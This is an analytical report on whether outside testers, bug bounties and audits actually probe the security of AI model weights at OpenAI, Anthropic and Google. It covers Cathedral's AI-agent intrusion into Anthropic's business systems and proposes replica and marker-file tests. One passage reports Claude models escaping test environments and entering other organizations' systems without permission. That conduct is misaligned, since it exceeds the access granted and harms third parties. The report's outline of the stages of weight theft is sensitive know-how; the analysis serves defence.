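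A researcher who goes too far can lose the legal protection of safe harbor as well as her reward. Anthropic alone decides whether she acted in good faith. By contrast, HackerOne's standard terms say the two sides should settle a disagreement about good faith by looking to common best practices in security research, which gives her a standard to appeal to besides the company's opinion.

The table compares the limits. "Unclear" means published accounts of OpenAI's rules don't settle the point, and "unaddressed" means the company's text has no rule on it.

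| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic, May 2026 | Google, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw | Must be consistently reproducible (safety program, 2026) | The minimum that reasonably proves it | Report at once; the panel considers maximum impact |
| Access to data | No violations of privacy (2023) | None, except by accident | No attempts to access anyone else's data |
| Keeping data | Unclear | Forbidden | Unaddressed |
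| Moving to further systems | Unclear | Unaddressed by name, but minimal proof leaves little room | Unaddressed by name, but only the researcher's own accounts are fair targets |
| Publication | After authorization, with a 90-day aim (2023) | After written confirmation | After reasonable advance notice |
| Safe harbor | Not for anyone who uses threats or extortion (2023) | If Anthropic finds good faith; not for threats or extortion | No clause in the general rules |

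### A web flaw that exposes an internal credential

The first Norwood example left open whether a researcher who finds an internal login credential may try it. Suppose she is testing a web product from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google with her own account, and her settings page also shows a login credential for an internal server.

A researcher who comes across a credential on a page by accident has broken no rule so far. She can report the page, explain how to reproduce the problem and delete her copy of the credential. That is enough for the company to fix the page and cancel the credential. But she can't know whether somebody else saw it first, so the company has to search its own logs.

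Her next step would be to log in once. She could argue to Anthropic that a single login is the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability, because an expired credential is harmless. Anthropic could answer that the page leaks secrets even if this credential has expired, and that the account isn't hers. Google's rule that researchers target only their own accounts also counts against logging in, and OpenAI's 2023 rules excluded attacks with leaked credentials. If she doesn't log in, only the company can find out whether the credential worked and what it gave access to.

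If a researcher logs in anyway and sees a list of folders and neighboring systems, she has deliberately accessed information stored on the company's systems. Google paid xdavidhu, who had listed the contents of a storage bucket several times, but another researcher couldn't rely on the same tolerance. Even with her list, the company would still have to trace everything else the account could reach.

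The credential that let a researcher in might also work on a neighboring system, but none of the three companies clearly permits her to enter it. That leaves the company's own testers to find out whether that system requires a second login check and whether anyone would notice an unfamiliar user.

A researcher who found a folder of model weights would have to leave it alone. Anthropic forbids her to download data, and Google forbids her to compromise data that isn't hers. Some of the most important defenses, such as approval by several people or a cap on outgoing traffic, start to work only when someone tries to take the files. She can't make that attempt, so the company has to stage one itself to test those defenses.

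She could ask for permission at any of these points, as xdavidhu did, but the company would probably tell her to stop. That is usually the right answer for the company too, because it has a live credential to cancel and can't easily tell a researcher looking around from a thief who has found the same page.

The cost is that bounty reports contain little information about the later defenses. For a route through a public product, the chance that an attacker gets the weights is

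*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃,

where *p*₁ is the chance of getting through the product, *p*₂ the chance of getting from there to the systems around the weights, and *p*₃ the chance of getting the weights out. The last two assume that the attacker has passed the earlier stages. Say that *p*₁ is 10 percent at two companies. If *p*₂ and *p*₃ are both 50 percent at the first company, an attacker succeeds 2.5 percent of the time. If both are 1 percent at the second, the figure is 0.001 percent. The second company's weights are 2,500 times safer from this kind of attack, yet the two companies could receive identical bounty reports.

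### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

A case from October 2026 came closer than most to the later steps. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup focused on military work, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral's founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a now-defunct US cost-cutting body. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarizes the Washington Post's report of October 26, which drew on a draft of Cathedral's findings.

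Cathedral's agents were working under Anthropic's bug bounty. By Anthropic's account, they first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Cathedral then turned to business software made by other companies, which Anthropic and many other firms use for administration and sales. Cathedral said its agents found paths to sensitive information through this software in less than 12 hours. The information included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a detailed Chinese retelling of the Post's report.

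Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* that Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, answered that the hack had really taken "several days". Both figures could be right if Cathedral started counting when it changed routes. The longer figure more fairly measures the whole effort against Anthropic, but the shorter one may matter more to other companies that use the same business software, because an attacker who already knows the route can skip the days of failed attempts.

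Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These contained business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or Claude users' conversations.

An Anthropic spokesperson also told the Post that monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that the company had shut off access the same day, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The statement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic did so on the day of the alert, cutting the intrusion short, or on the day of Cathedral's report, in which case Cathedral may have kept its access until it reported the intrusion.

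Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it, 凤凰网 reports.

Slack and human resources software belong to layer 4 of the seven layers, staff devices and business software. The IT systems could be more worrying because IT departments often manage employees' accounts, which would put an intruder near layer 3, cloud accounts and keys. But Anthropic's description doesn't identify which IT systems Cathedral reached.

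### The dispute over the rules

Anthropic accused Cathedral of failing to disclose all of its activity inside Anthropic's systems. If the accusation is true, this was a serious breach. Anthropic's May 2026 policy, assuming it still applied in October, requires researchers to report any data they access by accident, and a company can't clean up after a test without knowing what the testers accessed. Outsiders would need Cathedral's complete report and Anthropic's logs to judge the accusation.

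Graham also complained that Cathedral's approach was "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in third-party products. The old disclosure program excluded third-party systems, but the text of the May policy does not, which weakens the complaint. Graham may have had the separate asset list in mind. In any case, Anthropic could not authorize attacks on its vendors' systems.

OpenAI would have had more trouble making the same complaint in 2023, when its list of targets included its corporate accounts at third parties.

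Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with best practices. It said it had reported its findings through the testing program earlier in October and had notified the vendors, whose names it withheld for security reasons. Its spokesperson declined to comment to the press.

Anthropic's policy is stricter than the standard Cathedral claims to have met. Opening a single salary record to prove that the human resources system was exposed could count as minimal access, but the policy forbids any deliberate access to stored data. Cathedral could therefore have shown the restraint it claims and still have broken the rules. It may also have lost its safe harbor, though Wright, Yildirim and 凤凰网 mention no legal action. Despite the dispute, OpenAI announced in November that it would work with Cathedral.

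Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic had customers to reassure. Cathedral sells security services and was looking for customers in government and business, so a dramatic break-in at a famous AI company was good advertising. People familiar with the matter told the Post that Cathedral had wanted to highlight the security problems of leading US AI developers.

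Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. According to 凤凰网, he described the risk from outside applications connected to a company's systems as a hard problem everywhere, but thought Anthropic could have managed its software vendors better. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had also criticized the company for relying on conventional business software.

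Stamos's view fits the undisputed facts best. Anthropic's own software apparently withstood several days of attack while its vendors' products were breached within hours, as one would expect of a company that has put more effort into its own code than into the code it buys.

### Were the weights exposed, or safe?

A senior Trump administration official, whom the Post did not name, compared what Anthropic holds to nearly weapons-grade nuclear material. The official was shocked at how quickly Cathedral had got into the company's sensitive systems and feared that China might not be far behind.

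The case does not show that the weights were exposed. No account of it describes Cathedral's agents in the research network, the training cluster or the weight storage, and Cathedral would have had a strong commercial reason to advertise such access. If Anthropic protects its weights roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, an intruder in the sales software would still have needed a way into the research network and then the approval of several people to reach the weights.

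The break-in makes the early part of a theft look easier. Internal messages can reveal who works with the weights, which could help a thief choose whom to phish, and employees sometimes paste passwords and keys into chats. A spy who reached the same Slack messages would have had good reason to keep reading and would not have been bound by the bounty policy's limits.

The case also does not show that the weights were safe. Graham's statement that the hack did not affect them is probably true, since Anthropic can check its logs and Cathedral has not contradicted him. But the researchers may never have tried to go further. If Cathedral kept to minimal access, as it says it did, or stopped because the rules required it, its agents would have stayed away from the weights even if the remaining defenses were weak.

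A rough calculation shows how little the outcome should change anyone's mind. Suppose that before hearing the result, someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a usable path led from the systems Cathedral reached to the weights. Suppose also that there was a 10 percent chance that the agents looked for such a path, and that they would have found an existing one half the time. If the path existed, the chance that they would still fail to reach the weights was

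1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95,

or 95 percent. If it didn't exist, the chance was 100 percent. On learning that the agents did not reach the weights, this person should lower the estimate from 50 percent to about 48.7 percent. If the agents certainly never looked, it should stay at 50.

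## Outsiders invited to test internal systems

At least one outside firm has tested the part of OpenAI where it trains models and stores their weights. OpenAI mentioned this consultancy in June 2024 but didn't name it. OpenAI has since named SpecterOps, Cathedral and Hacktron as firms it invited to test its systems. None of the three appears to have a public brief to try to reach model weights.

An invitation like these is easier to judge if we know who chose the tester, which systems the company named, whether it expressly included weight infrastructure, and what it published. A testing firm may go easy on a client that chose it, in the hope of more work. Vague wording about systems could cover anything from a login page to the weight storage. If a company publishes no findings, outsiders can't tell whether an attack failed or was never tried.

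*Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI used its own strongest models, rather than outsiders, to test the boundaries around its training and evaluation systems.

### SpecterOps

OpenAI named the security company SpecterOps as a partner on March 26, 2025, in the post announcing its higher maximum bounty. SpecterOps was to carry out "realistic simulated attacks across our infrastructure, including corporate, cloud and production environments". OpenAI wanted to find flaws and get better at detecting and responding to intruders.

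The three environments match several of the seven layers described earlier. "Corporate" suggests layer 4 (staff devices and business software), and "cloud" suggests layer 3 (cloud accounts and keys). "Production" normally means the live systems behind a product, which would be layers 1 and 2. Layer 2 matters most here because a tester who took control of a serving system might be able to copy a model without accessing its storage.

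So SpecterOps has probably tested some weight infrastructure. But OpenAI doesn't mention the research environment, which contains the training cluster and the weight storage, and which it had treated as a distinct area nine months earlier. The word "including" means OpenAI's list may be incomplete, so the research environment could still have been covered. SpecterOps might also have reached that environment from the corporate network, if its contract allowed it to go that far.

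How close testers may get to the weights depends on that contract. Suppose that Norwood, the invented developer, hires a firm to attack its corporate, cloud and production environments. Under one version of the contract, the testers start with an employee's laptop and may attack any system they can reach from it, up to copying a harmless file that Norwood has placed beside its weights. Under another, they must stop once they control the corporate network, and they may not touch any storage account that holds weights. Norwood could truthfully announce either test in the same words.

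Even under the narrower contract, Norwood would learn whether its security staff notice an intruder moving around inside, which it can't learn from its bounty, because a simulated attack can go on long enough to test this. The attack may also include methods that bounties forbid. In the same post, OpenAI mentions a recent phishing campaign against its employees but doesn't disclose whether SpecterOps may phish them too.

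OpenAI called the assessments continuous. Repeated testing is better than a single test, because a company that keeps building clusters and hiring staff will soon have systems that the testers never saw. But the announcement is now 20 months old and contains no findings. According to the announcement, the partnership is also meant to produce advanced training material that improves the security skills of OpenAI's models.

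The post also covers OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, which had funded 28 projects from more than a thousand applications. These grants pay outsiders to research subjects such as detecting attacks and keeping models from leaking private training data, but they don't invite the researchers to attack OpenAI's own network.

### The unnamed red teams of December 2025

OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025) that it was working with unnamed "expert red teaming organizations", which play the role of attackers. Their job was to try to get past "all of our defenses" from end to end, as a determined and well-resourced adversary might.

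That brief probably doesn't cover the weights, although its wording, read on its own, is the broadest OpenAI has published and seems to include them. OpenAI lists the work among its measures against malicious use of its models, next to training them to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what customers do with them. The red teams were there to evaluate its "safety mitigations", so their work probably has more in common with the private jailbreak bounties than with a break-in at a data center.

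The broader reading has some support, though. OpenAI places access controls, infrastructure hardening and limits on outgoing traffic at the base of the same set of defenses. These also protect weights, and a team that really did work end to end would encounter them.

In the same post, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners, who were to advise on the boundary between useful capabilities and potential misuse. That role does not involve testing OpenAI's systems.

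### Cathedral and the security sprint

On November 2, 2026, a week after the Washington Post reported that Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would take part in its next "internal security sprint", a short, concentrated effort to find and fix flaws. Cathedral's researchers were to work alongside OpenAI's teams, using its models to "challenge our defenses".

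OpenAI was vaguer about the targets than it had been with SpecterOps. It referred to "our systems" and "our platforms", and its description of Cathedral's role doesn't single out any environment or mention weights. "Internal" may mean that the researchers start with access that the public doesn't have, which would be a big advantage over a bounty. Or it may mean only that OpenAI is running the sprint.

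OpenAI's *The Defense Factory*, a page about automating security work with AI agents, describes a recent sprint in which OpenAI used its latest cybersecurity models to find, check and fix flaws across the company. More than 250 people took part, working with the urgency of a response to a real attack. OpenAI also counted the urgent fixes from that period, but it notes that a fix marked complete in its records has not necessarily been independently verified.

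Outside researchers could help test fixes. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive and co-founder, listed this among the things the two companies would do together. An engineer who has repaired a flaw tends to check that the original attack no longer works, while someone from another company may be quicker to try a slightly different one.

Cathedral's independence is harder to judge. Kliger praised OpenAI before the sprint had taken place, saying in OpenAI's announcement that the company was "setting an important example." Such praise is ordinary courtesy between business partners, but it is also a reason not to treat Cathedral as a neutral judge of OpenAI's defenses. A young security company also benefits from being able to name OpenAI as a client.

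A dispute over disclosure like the one Cathedral had with Anthropic is easier to avoid when testers work alongside the client's staff on the client's models. The client can then keep its own record and has less need to rely on the testers' account.

### Hacktron and connections to outside services

OpenAI announced its work with Hacktron on November 6, 2026, four days after the Cathedral sprint. The work will assess whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

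Hacktron is an obvious choice, since rootxharsh and colleagues got from an externally hosted help forum to OpenAI's internal code in July. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI invites the same company to study the type of connection that made this possible. OpenAI still can't authorize attacks on another company's servers, so Hacktron presumably has to test OpenAI's end of each connection or get separate permission for the other end.

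This is the narrowest and clearest of the named invitations. The connections belong mostly to layers 1 and 4, far from the weight storage. A thief could still use them, because an employee's linked account can lead to internal code. Hacktron's tests could therefore help block the first step of a route to the weights, but they wouldn't show how hard the remaining steps would be.

EconoTimes also mentions OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which gives approved security companies access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models for their own products and client work. The program does not include an invitation to test OpenAI's own systems.

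### The invitations compared

| Tester and date of disclosure | Who chose the tester | Systems named | Weight infrastructure expressly included? | What OpenAI made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed consultancy, June 2024 | OpenAI | Research environment | In effect, since OpenAI trains models and keeps weights there | That the test took place |
| SpecterOps, March 2025 | OpenAI | Corporate, cloud and production environments | No, though production probably includes serving systems | The firm's name and the three environments |
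| Unnamed red teams, December 2025 | OpenAI | Safety mitigations; "all of our defenses" | No | The purpose of the work |
| Cathedral, November 2, 2026 | OpenAI | "Our systems" and "our platforms" | Not in the description of Cathedral's role | The firm's name and how it would work |
| Hacktron, November 6, 2026 | OpenAI | Connections to third-party services | Not in EconoTimes' account | The firm's name and the subject of the work |

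The best-documented testers did the work least related to model weights, and an unnamed tester ran the test that came closest to the weights. The company may have withheld the name for security, because naming a firm that has tested its weight storage would tell spies who might know how that storage is laid out. Without the name, the public can't judge how good the most relevant test was.

OpenAI chose the tester in every case, so it could also decide where the testing stopped. The tests still have some value, since a company that only wanted praise would be unlikely to pick Hacktron, which had embarrassed OpenAI in July.

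An earlier project, the extraction work by Carlini and colleagues, does better on two of the four facts: it was expressly aimed at weights, and the team published its method and most of its results. OpenAI permitted the work, but it tested only what a model's answers reveal, not the systems that store the weights.

### Anthropic, Google and government testers

OpenAI's announcements don't show what Anthropic and Google do. Either company could have hired a firm like SpecterOps years ago, under a contract that keeps even the firm's name confidential. For both, these four facts should be graded "not established" rather than "none". Their own safety frameworks and security reports are the place to look for a better answer.

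Anthropic has at least invited outsiders it chose to do security work, through its private bounties. Which systems they could test is not public, so those programs establish only the first of the four facts. Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems doesn't count as invited testing of this kind, because Cathedral was working under the bounty.

Google is a more complicated case because it builds its own cloud. A test of Google Cloud's production environment could bear on the security of model weights if Google keeps the weights on the same machines as customer data, or under the same access controls, but it might be almost irrelevant if the weights are kept separate. An announcement that an outside firm had tested "Google Cloud" would therefore not be enough to show that the firm had tested weight infrastructure.

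Government agencies could also make good testers, since some of them know how state-backed hackers work. OpenAI mentions government laboratories in its March 2025 post as partners that help it measure and train its models' security skills, not as testers of its own defenses. A government test of weight storage might well be secret, so a lack of public announcements would be weak evidence that none had happened.

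### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

EU rules can also prompt companies to bring in outsiders. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models. Following the Code is voluntary, but the Act's obligations are legally binding.

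The Code is quite detailed about protecting weights, which it calls model parameters. A company that signs it commits to:

- keep a secure register of every device and location where it stores weights that it hasn't released;
- encrypt them in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, in memory that doesn't keep data;
- restrict physical access to data centers and inspect them for unauthorized people or devices;
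- check at least every six months which people and programs may use interfaces to the weights.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal, and may phase the measures in as its models become more capable. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The requirements on testing are looser. The Code refers to public bug bounties for "public-facing endpoints", the parts of a system that anyone on the internet can reach. These are roughly layer 1, so a company could meet this expectation with a bounty that never mentions weight storage. Signatories also commit to frequent red-teaming of their network and physical access controls, which could easily include the systems that hold weights, but the red team may consist entirely of employees.

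Outside security reviews come in only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and then "as appropriate". The company is likely to be the first judge of its own expertise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all employ security specialists, and each could argue that its expertise is adequate. The condition is a little odd, because a team that has overlooked a weakness may also overestimate its ability to find weaknesses.

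The Code is much stricter about outside evaluation of the models themselves, where independent evaluators are the default. A company can go without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must then justify the omission in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. It doesn't have to give a similar justification for skipping an outside security review.

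The Code doesn't expressly require anyone, inside or outside the company, to try to steal the weights from storage. The closest requirement is a "thorough review" of software interfaces that have access to the weights. A security team has to look for flaws and leaks in them, but this can be the company's own team, and automated reviews can be enough if they meet the standard the company applies to its other sensitive code.

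The Code does put some pressure on companies, indirectly, to do more outside testing. Signatories must explain to the AI Office how their security measures meet the goals they have set, including how far they follow relevant guidance. The Code's example of such guidance is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which recommends at level 3 that an elite outside team test a company's defenses. A company that measured itself honestly against that level would have to admit in writing if it hadn't done this, though it could still comply with the Code.

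The AI Office may also see more than the public does. Companies must give it any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, while the reviewers still decide whether to publish their findings. For example, if SpecterOps had written a report on OpenAI's production systems, the AI Office might be able to read it while the public knew only that the work had taken place. A strict confidentiality clause in the contract could keep the report from the AI Office too.

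### The auditors due by December 31

Six US companies have agreed to let outsiders check some of their safety controls. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members.

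Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each is to hire its external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

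As Mascellino describes the accord, the auditor has to assess whether the company's controls work, but doesn't have to test how weights are stored. The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, which several signatories had recently struggled with. Anthropic, for instance, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission.

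An auditor could still learn something about how well the weights are protected. Suppose a model running in Norwood's training cluster finds a route to the internet that Norwood didn't know about. A thief who had already got into the cluster might be able to send the weights out by the same route. Checking that models can't get out therefore partly checks that weights can't either. It wouldn't reveal much about how a thief could get in, such as whether they could steal an administrator's login and copy the files from storage.

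An audit may also involve less hands-on work than SpecterOps' simulated attacks. An auditor can conclude that a control is in place by reading policies, interviewing staff and examining a sample of records, without trying to defeat the control. The accord allows either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", so one company could hire a firm that reviews documents while another hires one that attacks systems.

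None of the deadlines had passed in early December, so companies could still include weight storage in their audits and in the minimum standards due in January. The auditors' findings go to the board committee, so the public may learn as little from them as it has from SpecterOps.

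## Whether outsiders should be invited to test weight infrastructure

Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the White House accord obliges a developer to let outsiders try to steal its weights. RAND recommends outside testing, and other companies have defended it for their own sensitive systems. Their views suggest an argument in four steps:

1. Model weights are among the most valuable things OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold.
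2. Outsiders find flaws that insiders miss.
3. A test is better evidence for governments, customers and other third parties if the company neither employs nor chooses the testers.
4. Some outside testing should therefore reach weight infrastructure.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction, as are the objections and replies that have no name attached.

### Objections to each step

The first premise is hard to dispute, because training is expensive and nobody can recall a stolen copy. But it may support the opposite conclusion, that as few people as possible should get near the weights. Suppose that Norwood, the invented developer, faces a 2 percent chance in the next year of losing its weights through flaws that outside testers could find. If a test lets Norwood fix half of them, the chance falls by 1 percentage point. The test therefore reduces Norwood's overall risk only if letting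 the testers in adds less than 1 point, and Norwood could only guess at these numbers. The best reply is that a test can, if designed well, be useful without putting the real weights within reach.

Good recent evidence supports the second premise. In August 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, opened a challenge to break out of Vercel Sandbox, which runs customers' code in isolated virtual machines. According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), the researcher Paulos Yibelo reported gaining full control of the computer running a virtual machine from inside that machine. Vercel's chief executive confirmed on October 3 that the bounty had uncovered a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that keeps virtual machines apart. Many companies depend on KVM, so plenty of insiders had reason to look for such a flaw.

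Insiders, however, know far more about a weight store than an outsider can learn in a few weeks, and they can run the same AI tools, as OpenAI has done on its training systems. The argument for still inviting outsiders is that they don't share the staff's assumptions about where an attack will start. Hacktron started from a help forum, and Cathedral turned to vendors' software when Anthropic's own held up. A team in charge of weight storage might not have considered the forum or the vendors' software its responsibility.

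Apple makes a similar argument to the third premise for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that answer AI requests too demanding for its customers' devices. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, published in October 2024, Apple says it let researchers inspect the system in order to build public trust. IT Brief New Zealand quotes a blunter argument from Vercel: "Either the boundary gets tested on an attacker's schedule, or on ours".

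However, a company can't vouch for testers it didn't choose. If Norwood let strangers probe its research network, its security staff would have to decide whether each unfamiliar login belonged to a researcher or a spy, and a spy who was caught could claim to be a researcher. Labeling test traffic, as Anthropic has required, doesn't solve this, because a spy can use the label too.

Norwood could avoid most of the problem by letting another body, such as a government security agency or an insurer, choose the testers. Norwood would then know who was testing, when, and from which machines, and could treat everyone else as an intruder. A spy agency could still recruit one of the testers or break into a tester's laptop.

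Third parties also need to see some of the results, but a full report would reveal internal layouts. Apple accepts that risk for Private Cloud Compute and has published a detailed security guide and the source code of some key components. But Apple designed those servers to keep no user data after answering a request, whereas a weight store has to keep the weights a thief wants, so revealing its layout is more dangerous. Norwood could publish whether the testers succeeded but withhold their methods.

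The conclusion also faces a practical objection. Large training runs use many machines at once, and a careless tester could interrupt a run by crashing a server or filling up a disk. Google gave Ezequiel Pereira a similar reason when it told him to stop exploring App Engine. The risk of interruption is a strong argument against testing a live cluster during an important run, but not against testing between runs or on a copy of the cluster.

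A company may also have more useful work to do before it invites outside testing, which is more a reason to delay the testing than to rule it out. If outsiders had reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new controls on research jobs were unfinished, they would have told the company nothing new.

### What AI-written reports have done to bounties

Someone has to check every report, and AI has made reports very easy to write. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google plans to change the program's format and expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

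In March, Google warned about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google spent much of the same year praising AI for making bug hunting faster and more productive. The praise and the warning are consistent, because a tool that helps experts find real bugs also helps beginners write convincing reports of false ones.

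A bounty program can receive too many reports even when they are valid. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, paused its payouts earlier in 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports HackerOne's explanation that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Node.js, a widely used tool for running web applications, still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them.

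The risk of false reports is a serious objection to an open bounty on weight storage. Few engineers at any company can judge a report about such a system, and they are probably the same people who maintain its defenses. A thousand plausible but false reports could take up so much of their time that the weights end up less safe than before.

Still, Google's pause doesn't show that outside testing in general has stopped working. Google still accepted supply-chain reports through the paused program and encouraged researchers to try its other bounties. Open-source code is also unusually exposed to this problem because anyone can download it and ask a model to list its flaws, whereas nobody outside Norwood can do that with the settings of its weight store.

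GitHub responded to a growing queue by splitting its program in two. Since July 27, 2026, its public bounty has paid fixed amounts, from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. A permanent invite-only program pays from $1,000 to $30,000 or more. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) calculates that public payouts fell by at least half at every level. A critical flaw previously earned at least $20,000.

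Researchers qualify for GitHub's private bounty program with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low (GitHub, 2026). In the public program, newcomers get up to four initial reports to build a record. An AI developer could similarly use its public bounty to find people good enough to test deeper systems. But GitHub's thresholds measure skill, and a patient government hacker could meet them easily, so testers of weight storage would also need background checks.

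A company can also demand proof that is hard to fake. Vercel refused to pay for flaws found only by analyzing code and wanted "to see the boundary break". If a researcher repeatedly submits ineligible reports, including unvalidated AI findings, Apple may stop processing that researcher's reports for 180 days. It makes an exception for a report with clear proof, such as a captured marker that Apple had hidden in its software.

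### A replica with dummy weights

Norwood could build a second copy of its weight store, with the same software and settings, fill it with random numbers and invite outsiders to steal them. The real weights would be somewhere else, so a leak would do no harm, a crash would not interrupt training, and Norwood could let in many more people than it could on the real store.

Apple has done something similar with Private Cloud Compute. Researchers with a suitable Mac can download the server software and run it in a virtual machine. Most of it is identical to the software on Apple's own servers, though Apple had to adapt the startup process and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Researchers can change the software, look for flaws, and send requests to demonstration models.

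Apple's bounty for Private Cloud Compute pays up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs unauthorized code with any privileges the attacker chooses. A remote attack that reaches a user's request data pays up to $250,000, and accidental disclosure through a configuration mistake pays $50,000. Apple listed the same amounts in October 2026. Apple had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers across all its products between 2020 and October 2025, but that total doesn't show whether anyone had broken into Private Cloud Compute.

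Apple's bounty protects users' requests, not model weights. The replica also leaves out most of what surrounds the real servers, including administrators to phish, working keys to other systems and suppliers. Apple does offer rewards for attacks from a privileged position on the network, but a researcher working on her own Mac can't find out how hard it would be to reach that position.

Google's kvmCTF tests only the boundary between a virtual machine and the computer it runs on, called the host. *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) describes the terms at its June 2024 launch. A participant books a time slot, logs in to a virtual machine on a host set aside for the contest, and tries to attack the host through an unknown flaw in KVM. A successful participant gets a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. A complete escape from the virtual machine earns $250,000, reading any part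 of the host's memory $50,000, and crashing the host $20,000.

In 2026, a researcher named Kim published a KVM flaw called Januscape and claimed to have used it for a kvmCTF entry, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*. An attacker with one virtual machine could use the flaw to crash the host and every other customer's machine on it, on both Intel and AMD chips. If Kim's claim is true, testing in an environment without customers helped expose a flaw that puts customers at risk.

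Google Cloud uses KVM, so this research could protect any developer that serves a model there. But it covers only escapes from virtual machines, and an attacker who logs in with an administrator's stolen password doesn't need to escape from one.

Suppose Norwood's yearly risk of theft is 1 percent through flaws in its own software, 2 percent through stolen logins and bribed staff, and 1 percent through suppliers. A replica test that finds half of the software flaws would cut the total from about 4 percent to about 3.5 percent. That reduction is worthwhile, but most of the risk would remain, so Norwood would be wrong to tell a government that outsiders had tested its protection of the weights and found it sound.

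A replica also becomes outdated as engineers connect new tools to the real system and add temporary permissions that they forget to remove. Many thefts would depend on changes like these, which the replica doesn't have.

### A marker file beside the weights

Testing the real system means giving testers something harmless to steal. Norwood could do it as follows:

1. It fills a file with random numbers and publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the contents.
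2. It stores the file under the same access controls as the weights and asks a trusted outside party to confirm this.
3. Testers try to copy the file out of Norwood's network. They may not open or copy anything else in the store.
4. A tester who succeeds sends the file to the outside party, which checks it against the published fingerprint.

The fingerprint would let a third party verify a theft without taking Norwood's word for it or learning the route. False reports would be easy to reject, because a language model can't guess the contents of a long random file.

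Apple uses this kind of proof on a large scale. Its Target Flags, announced in October 2025, are markers inside its operating systems. Each flag corresponds to a particular level of control, such as the ability to run code, and determines the reward. Apple can check a captured flag automatically and confirm the payment before it fixes the flaw. Under the rules in place in June 2026, researchers who capture a flag partway through an attack can claim a reward at once and submit the complete chain later.

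That last rule would suit weight infrastructure. Norwood could put markers at several points on the way to the weights, such as in the cloud accounts, on the research network and in the weight store. These would show how far each attack got, which ordinary bounty reports rarely do.

One weakness of Apple's example is that researchers capture Target Flags on devices they control, and Apple's 2025 list of supported platforms doesn't include Private Cloud Compute. By contrast, a tester who reaches Norwood's marker has also reached the real weights. Norwood could put the marker in a separate account with identical controls, but testing there wouldn't reveal mistakes specific to the real account.

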